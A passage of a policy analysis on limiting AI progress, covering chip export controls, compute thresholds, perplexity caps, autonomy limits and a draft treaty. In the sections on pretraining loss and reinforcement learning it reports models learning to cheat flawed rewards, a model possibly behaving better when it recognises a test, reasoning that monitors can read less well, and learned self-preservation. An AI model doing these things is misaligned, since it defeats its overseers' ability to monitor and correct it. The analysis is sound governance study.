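| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | No |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Until April 2025 |

The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing score, but it could read its own memory faster. Memory speed matters when people use a model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every fragment of text it writes. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip reads them all each time, the H20 can write at most 57 fragments a second for one user, and the H100 at most 48. The 2023 rule therefore made the chips China could legally buy much worse for training and slightly better for answering questions.

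In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too, citing its memory and data rates, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. A few months later Washington agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider exports to China case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory rate below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200, an improved H100, falls inside both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not.

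Each revision restricted what Nvidia had preserved in its previous chip for China. The H800 had kept its processing power, so the 2023 rule limited processing power. The H20 had kept fast memory, so the government restricted that in 2025. A rule that required a licence for a chip exceeding *any* of several limits would have been harder to design around than the 2022 rule, since a maker would have had to stay within all of them.

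The controls still hindered Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, much as the American limits on encryption gave Brokat its first bank customers. China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before 2022, so the export rule mainly sped up an existing effort.

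### Counting the operations in a training run

Laws on AI models mostly use training compute to decide which developers have duties, and do not cap it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

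Training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's capability when the best models also took the most computation to train, but two developments have made it less reliable.

Developers now get more from each operation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If training a model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations one year, training an equally able model two years later would take about 10<sup>25</sup>, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer cover it.

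Models can also use more computation after training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a developer can improve such a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. This computation does not add to the training total. These models learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, which the American laws do count toward that total, but in the early reasoning models this stage took little computation compared with pretraining.

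By 2026, training compute had become a less reliable proxy for a model's capability. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. These included models that were ahead of everyone else's when they appeared. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the point in an essay published the same day.

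Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the essay's author, goes further. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. He thinks the total for one run is no longer meaningful. But he still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

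Nothing suggests that Anthropic limited its models' training compute to avoid the law. A company designing to the threshold would end up just under it, as the Japanese cars ended up just over their weight steps, but many Claude models used far fewer operations than the threshold. The law's duties are also light compared with the value of a leading model. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That would cover more of today's models, but at the rate in the example above, a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would fall below the new threshold too in a little over two years.

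### A common limit on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and that tracking progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI.

To compute pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, an evaluator shows the model text it has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the evaluator then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gave the correct fragments probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the negative logarithms are 0.51, 1.20 and 0.92, and the loss is 0.88. The exponential of the loss, 2.4, is the perplexity, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it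 had been choosing among 2.4 equally likely fragments each time.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for the first time, although this revealed the company's progress to competitors. The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model of November 2026. The fall from 0.99 to 0.732 means that the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 37 to 48 per cent.

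Pretraining loss is a useful measure because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and does not top out, as exam scores do when every model gets near 100 per cent. It can also be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model may learn bad behaviour.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the chain-of-thought monitor, a program that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

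Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". In their view, limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

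Neither essay gives a first limit. Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. This accurately describes what anyone has committed to so far, but it is too harsh on the design, since a limit tied to a monitoring milestone could stop development for years if nobody reached the milestone.

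Pachocki did indicate where a limit might matter. He expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking whether models behave as intended to get worse as models improve.

OpenAI's pretraining loss is close to that range. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four at the faster rate, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate. A limit in that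 range would therefore need agreement, measurement and some means of enforcement by early 2027.

The recent acceleration may partly be an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI measured every model on the same passages of its own program code and acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this method produced the shape of the curve. The blog doubts this but does not rule it out.

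### Whose loss is lower?

A common limit on pretraining loss also has to mean the same thing at every company. OpenAI's published losses run from 0.99 down to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's models predict text three times better.

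Part of the difficulty is that companies differ in how they cut text into tokens, the fragments that a model predicts. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Smaller fragments are easier to guess, so the loss per token is lower. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.9 per token and uses 1.3 tokens per word, while another has a loss of 0.65 and uses 1.8. Both have a loss of 1.17 per word, but a rule against going below 0.7 per token would stop only the second.

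OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens would be easy. They are probably right about the arithmetic, since evaluators can measure the loss per word or per character on a shared set of texts. Choosing the texts is harder. A company that trains mostly on code would score better on code than on novels, and developers would have to keep the texts out of their training data while still letting an outsider check the score.

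### The stronger model that would have passed

Anthropic responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki for publishing the data and released Anthropic's own curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first difficulty is that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. A hypothetical limit at 0.88 shows the difficulty.

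| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Under a limit of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit stops GPT-4.5 but allows o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. It also doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, although reinforcement learning and longer reasoning put o1 15.5 points ahead. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

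Kaplan concludes that loss gives a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text very well will be capable even with little further training, but one that predicts text only moderately well may be even more capable. This is a serious flaw in a limit on loss alone, but it matters less for Pachocki's actual proposal, which mentions other measurements. A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.88 *or* an index above 145, for example, would stop both GPT-4.5 and o3.

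Loss and capability have moved together more closely in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's strongest public models fell from 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.248 for Fable 5.1 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, while their scores on the capability index rose from 169.9 to 174.6 and then 179.4. The November model, with a loss of 0.225, scored 186.3. The score rose each time loss fell, but not in proportion. A fall of 0.002 came with a gain of 4.7 points, and the next fall, more than five times as large, came with a gain of 4.8. METR similarly found that the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's loss brought no comparable acceleration in the capability index, according to 机器之心. A regulator could use loss to rank successive models from one company, but not to predict how dangerous the next one would be.

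### Making the number worse on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could skip this step, report a higher loss, and make up the difference during reinforcement learning. It could also add a second training goal alongside prediction, or use a method such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once and produces no directly comparable loss.

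For pretraining loss, the *k* from the car example is close to zero. Adding weight to a car uses more steel and fuel, and customers notice, but nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse figure loses no sales. To lower its score on the capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie.

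Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the LessWrong post, thinks a company could easily raise its perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. The post's author replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but conceded that a company could trivially sabotage its score on a known set of texts. Much depends on whether an outsider can inspect the training code. Even then, intent would be hard to prove, because researchers already experiment with training recipes that never shrink the adjustments, for reasons unrelated to regulation.

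### Pushing research towards reinforcement learning

The third objection is that companies could redirect their efforts. If they may not improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models, and perhaps to slip ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

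Kaplan thinks the new direction, reinforcement learning, would be more dangerous. A mistake in the reward, or score, teaches the model to cheat, and optimising more heavily against that reward makes this worse. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents in which models misbehaved.

He also published scores from an automated audit of four Claude models of the same generation that had gone through this later training. Higher scores mean more misaligned behaviour, and the models with stronger pretraining scored lower: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. On this account, a smarter base model generalises better from the later training in good behaviour.

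Four models from one company are limited evidence for that conclusion, and Kaplan calls it preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. The audit compares larger base models with smaller ones and does not test the effect of adding much more reinforcement learning to the same base model.

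OpenAI has a competing worry that a model with stronger pretraining can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening. OpenAI found that its models could do more without written reasoning as their loss fell, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan argues that the monitoring programs can improve along with pretraining, so he still regards a limit on pretraining alone as the greater risk.

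Each company has evidence for the danger it describes, but nobody has compared the two dangers on one scale. An experiment could train two models to the same capability score, one from a large base model with light reinforcement learning and the other from a small base model with heavy reinforcement learning, then compare how often they misbehave and how often a monitor catches them. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether a limit on loss would push research in a safer or more dangerous direction.

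### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open reasoning models that have the same perplexity but different release dates. These models' weights are public, so anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, the models' capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

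This suggests that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Half is an upper limit because a real cap would move money and researchers to the unrestricted stages, which would then improve faster than before. However, open developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so part of their progress at a fixed perplexity may have come from rivals whose pretraining was still improving. They would lose this source of progress if every company stopped at the same limit, so the slowdown could be larger. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed companies.

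History gives some support to the lower estimates of the effect. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI was under no limit in those years, but its models still improved enormously, mostly through reinforcement learning and reasoning.

### Measures that are harder to dodge

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measures. The first is a general capability index, taken after all training so that it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. The second is direct testing of whether a model can evade the programs that monitor it. For the third, companies would track how much AI speeds up their own research and how much of that work people still oversee.

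Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access similar to employees', and test models the public cannot see, to make the figures trustworthy. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting such evaluators. Kaplan also links the measures to a proposed delay before a new model helps build its successors.

This set avoids most of the faults he identifies in loss. However, the index depends on tests that companies can train for and on which models eventually score near the maximum, which is the problem Pachocki wanted perplexity to solve. Tests of evasion may fail if a model recognises them. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki has yet proposed a number at which anyone would have to stop.

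Others would limit the inputs to research rather than the models. Stein-Perlman argues that any rule about finished models lets companies keep accumulating better methods, which they could use all at once when the rule ended or which a rival might steal. He prefers a cap on computation, which would cover experiments as well as the final training run, and so would include the computation that Kaplan says still matters.

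Companies would then have a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that is hard to evade in this way. They want it to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it applies, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They ignore activities that use little computation. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would be impossible to evade but would include safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some narrow safety work and product development, and would drop those exemptions if they proved too hard to enforce.

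## Limits on autonomy and on AI that builds AI

An inspector cannot tell from a model's training compute and pretraining loss whether it will answer exam questions or run a company's bank account. Several proposals therefore limit attributes closer to the feared harm, namely how far a system acts without a person and how much of the work of building its successors AI does. Most aim to redirect AI towards safer forms, though one draft treaty would come close to halting general progress.

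### Three attributes in combination

The greatest danger, according to the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes from systems that are strong in three attributes at once:

- *Autonomy* is strong if a system can carry out long or complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A self-driving car qualifies, but GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, does not.
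- *Generality* is strong if a system handles many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- *Intelligence* is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold qualifies, and so does OpenAI's later model o3.

The requirements grow as a system gains more of these attributes. Most rows of the table include a *safety case*, which is a developer's documented argument that the risk from a system stays below a set level.

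| Strong attributes | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits, with official approval |
| Three | Official approval of a safety plan | Stricter safety case, plus controls such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Any number, but above 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training or 10<sup>20</sup> a second in use | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden likewise |

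A system with two strong attributes would stay legal, but its developer would need permission to release it. Aguirre calls the permitted systems *Tool AI*. They include expert systems that only answer questions, narrow systems such as AlphaFold, and combinations of limited components that people supervise.

The leading commercial models have plausibly gained all three attributes since Aguirre published the essay in March 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now spend four to eight hours at a time on research tasks. A rule meant to keep a future product off the market would now apply to products already in use, and withdrawing a popular product is politically harder than blocking one before its release.

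Aguirre also claims that "good regulation just changes the direction, not amount, of innovation". The history of scrubbers contradicts this as a general rule. After 1990, inventors made scrubbers better at removing pollution but obtained fewer patents than before.

### A scale of human control

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would limit only autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, decides how to use tools, and decides whether to take another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code by itself.

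They argue that the risks to people grow with each increase in autonomy. They would stop short of full autonomy, which leaves semi-autonomous systems as the substitute. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted a disaster by checking other warning systems.

An inspector could place a system on this scale by reading its program, without judging how clever the model is. But the scale is an imperfect measure of danger. A coding assistant that writes and runs code inside a sealed test computer ranks at the top, while a system that can only choose which bank transfers to make ranks lower. Banning the top level would remove a product that software developers now use every day and still allow some riskier ones.

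### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to remove a different attribute, the pursuit of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It could speed up research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build smarter AI more safely. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in June 2025 to build it, divides agency into intelligence, *affordances* (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and Scientist AI would keep the intelligence without the goal-directedness.

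Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think current training can instil unwanted goals in two ways. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them, which can teach a model to influence people. Their alternative has four parts:

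1. Software rewrites the training text as records of who said what. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe".
2. A program called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable statements are. These include unobserved ones, such as "the bridge is safe", that might explain what people wrote.
3. Training rewards the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data. The effects of its answers on the world never count.
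4. Separate code, which people can read, decides what to do with an answer. It withholds any answer that the Predictor rates as too likely to cause harm.

The safety argument is that a catastrophe would require the Predictor to understate danger consistently, over many questions. Few of the possible Predictors would do that by chance, and nothing in the training favours them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

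probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, before training begins, and *C* is the factor by which training might raise that share.

For example, suppose a catastrophe requires the Predictor to understate the danger on 40 questions, and a randomly chosen Predictor does so on each with probability one half. If the errors are independent, *R* is 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. Even if training multiplied the share by a million, the risk would be only about one in a million.

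The errors may well not be independent. A network that understates the danger of one cyberattack will probably do the same for similar attacks, which could make *R* far larger. Nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a working system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software in the first step must do but do not provide it. Their proof also does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

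It would be hard to test whether a model has goals, but an auditor could check whether it was trained on the results of its own actions. A rule against such training would forbid much of the reinforcement learning used to build today's leading models. LawZero offers a substitute, but so far no rule gives developers a reason to adopt it.

Nvidia donated computing power to LawZero in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026), and Canada and Germany backed the organisation with $300 million in September (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would block harmful actions by other companies' models, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. The guardrail would make other firms' agents safer without replacing them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden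 Agenda* (2026) reports that its researchers are now working on agentic extensions of the Predictor, so even this programme does not expect to avoid agents entirely.

### Why autonomy is hard to leave out

The main objection to these proposals is an argument in four steps:

1. Customers pay for autonomy.
2. Anyone can cheaply add autonomy to a capable model that lacks it.
3. A limit on autonomy must therefore cover the model itself, because a limit on the finished product is easy to undo.
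4. A limit on capable models halts general progress instead of redirecting it.

There is good evidence that customers want autonomy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, the company's personal agent, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). On 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Sign-ups do not show how much people let the agents do unsupervised, but the companies plainly expect demand to grow. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) lists giving everyone "a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) among OpenAI's three main aims.

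The claim that autonomy is easy to add is partly right. A short program can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by giving it a goal, asking for the next step, carrying out that step, reporting the result and asking again. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their Predictor inside an agent. For example, if a predictor can estimate which of twenty emails is most likely to win a contract, a few lines of code can send that email.

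However, a cheap program is not enough to make an agent reliable, because small errors add up over a long task such as a cyberattack. Developers achieve reliability largely through reinforcement learning on long tasks, which takes data, skill and computation. A rule against this training could keep a new model from becoming a good agent, at least until someone else trained it further. Aguirre suggests training models with a deliberately weak ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such limits come too late for the leading models, which have already been trained on long tasks.

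The step from products to models holds for models with published weights, because anyone can put them inside an agent. It is weaker for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can see when a customer uses one as an agent and block that use. Agents also need email accounts, payment services and cloud computers that other firms control, much as nudification sites need search engines and web hosts.

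Whether a cap on computation redirects AI development depends on how strict the cap is. Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations is ten times what Kaplan, of Anthropic, thinks a developer would need for any single training run to stay at the frontier. A cap that loose would halt very little, but one tight enough to prevent good agents would also stop many models that people use only to ask questions.

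### Liability, licences and rules on deployment

Defenders of limits on autonomy can reply that the law only needs to make autonomy less profitable than the alternative, not impossible. Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three attributes strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm their system caused even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would keep the ordinary rules, but a system would count as passive only if it stayed passive "even under modest modification".

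Strict liability could change which version of a product a company sells. Suppose an autonomous agent would earn its maker 100 and cause expected harm of 50, while a version that asks permission before important steps would earn 70 and cause expected harm of 5. If victims usually recover a tenth of their losses, the maker keeps 95 from the first and 69.5 from the second, so it sells the autonomous agent. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm and keeps 50 from the first and 65 from the second, so it sells the supervised one.

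The incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage could pay at most 1 per cent of the cost. Aguirre therefore also proposes personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence, court orders to stop dangerous work and, later, licences. Licences apply before the harm happens, but officials would have to decide whether a system was "strong" in each attribute, and developers would argue about borderline cases.

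Rules on deployment would leave a capable model legal but restrict what it can reach. Kervin (2026) reports in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that in October 2026 Bengio, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called for models capable of hacking to have no internet connection by default. An internet connection is easier to check than a model's goals. The rule would hinder customers who want an agent that can hack to test their own defences, and it would be almost impossible to enforce on models whose weights have been published.

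### How much AI research AI already does

A limit on autonomous products would not apply to the agents that developers use in their own laboratories. Pachocki expects AI to do more and more of the work of developing its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He says OpenAI directs its research towards this goal because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice.

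Regulators or companies that want to limit AI's share of research first have to measure it. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents do much of the routine work while people still direct it. In mid-August 2026, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams no longer held office hours to help researchers because agents handled much of that work. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning, according to Fortune.

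Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two companies measured different things, so their figures do not show which is further ahead. A company could also improve either figure without changing much, for example by asking employees to approve each step with a click.

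Aguirre's way of counting computation would indirectly limit AI that builds AI. A model trained on another model's output would have that model's training compute added to its own. A model that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and learned from text written by a model that took 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> would count as 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which is over his cap. But the added compute wouldn't include material that a person has significantly changed, so a developer near the cap would have a reason to pay people to edit its training data.

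### A wait before the next generation

Developers have asked for slower progress as well as for measurement. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

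His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The restricted attribute is the use of a new model for AI research. Developers could still build stronger models, and the previous model is the obvious substitute during the wait.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. If each generation takes six months, adding a 75-day wait to each one slows development by 29 per cent. If AI cuts each generation to two months, the same wait slows it by 56 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because these figures assume that all work on the next generation stops during the wait, whereas people and older models would continue working on it.

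The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger", and companies could design models to stay just below the threshold. Suppose the rule applied to any gain of at least five points on Anthropic's capability index. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8, so neither would have triggered the wait despite a combined gain of 9.5. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would close this gap. Enforcement would still depend on inspectors inside the companies, because outsiders cannot see which model an engineer is using.

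Amodei does not support a general pause, but Anthropic has delayed its own next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to gain time for security work. This shows that a leading company will accept a short wait without a law, but one short delay is weak evidence of whether it would do so while a rival was pulling ahead.

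### A treaty against superintelligence

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to delay AI substantially smarter than people, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty would limit how large training runs can be, where chips can be located and what research can be done.

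Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, and those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This chip limit complements the training limits. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at half speed on average, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

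A limit on computation would not be enough by itself, because methods improve. The computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). At those rates, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fit under the treaty's limit after one to just over four years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

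People could keep using existing models and training small ones. Barnett, who helped write the treaty, thinks research restrictions should ideally cover only work that raises general ability, and that monitors should allow some training for narrow, safe purposes. A company could then build a model to search for new drugs, but could not publish a better general method of training models.

A project's purpose is a poor guide to its results. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on machine translation. A rule that exempted applications would probably have allowed that work, and a rule strict enough to block it would also have stopped a good deal of ordinary research.

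The treaty comes close to halting the development of general models. Its training limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the danger of extinction justifies it. They also think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

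In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. Aguirre replies that only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, so officials could check compliance through them. That works well for new chips and large data centres, but it is less convincing for a limit of 16 chips, because inspectors would have to look for equipment that fits in a cupboard.

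### Can governments still impose limits later?

Barnett believes that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI, even if they do not yet want to. Chips are spreading, some through smuggling, and better methods let developers train strong models on less equipment. Rules on researchers would also matter less once AI could do the research, because inspectors can interview people but cannot easily find every copy of a program.

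Creating a dangerous model would be the hardest change to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so a country could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett rates developing such a model, releasing it and continuing to improve training methods as almost impossible to undo. Existing chips would be difficult to track down again once lost, while companies' political influence and governments' refusal of inspections would be reversible.

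He also argues that steering AI takes largely the same machinery as halting it, since a government has to know who is training what in either case. If he is right, proposals to redirect AI depend on the same disappearing conditions as the treaty. But his argument applies only to governments that want a high degree of certainty. Strict liability and company reports do not require officials to monitor every large computer, so those tools would remain available for longer, though with less assurance that everyone was complying.

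Kaplan's view that training compute has become a poor measure of a single model supports MIRI's argument that the opportunity is shrinking, although he draws a different conclusion about what to regulate. Barnett admits that nobody can tell when the point of no return will come. He recommends starting with measures that cost relatively little today and would preserve the choice. Most of these depend on one of them, keeping track of AI chips.
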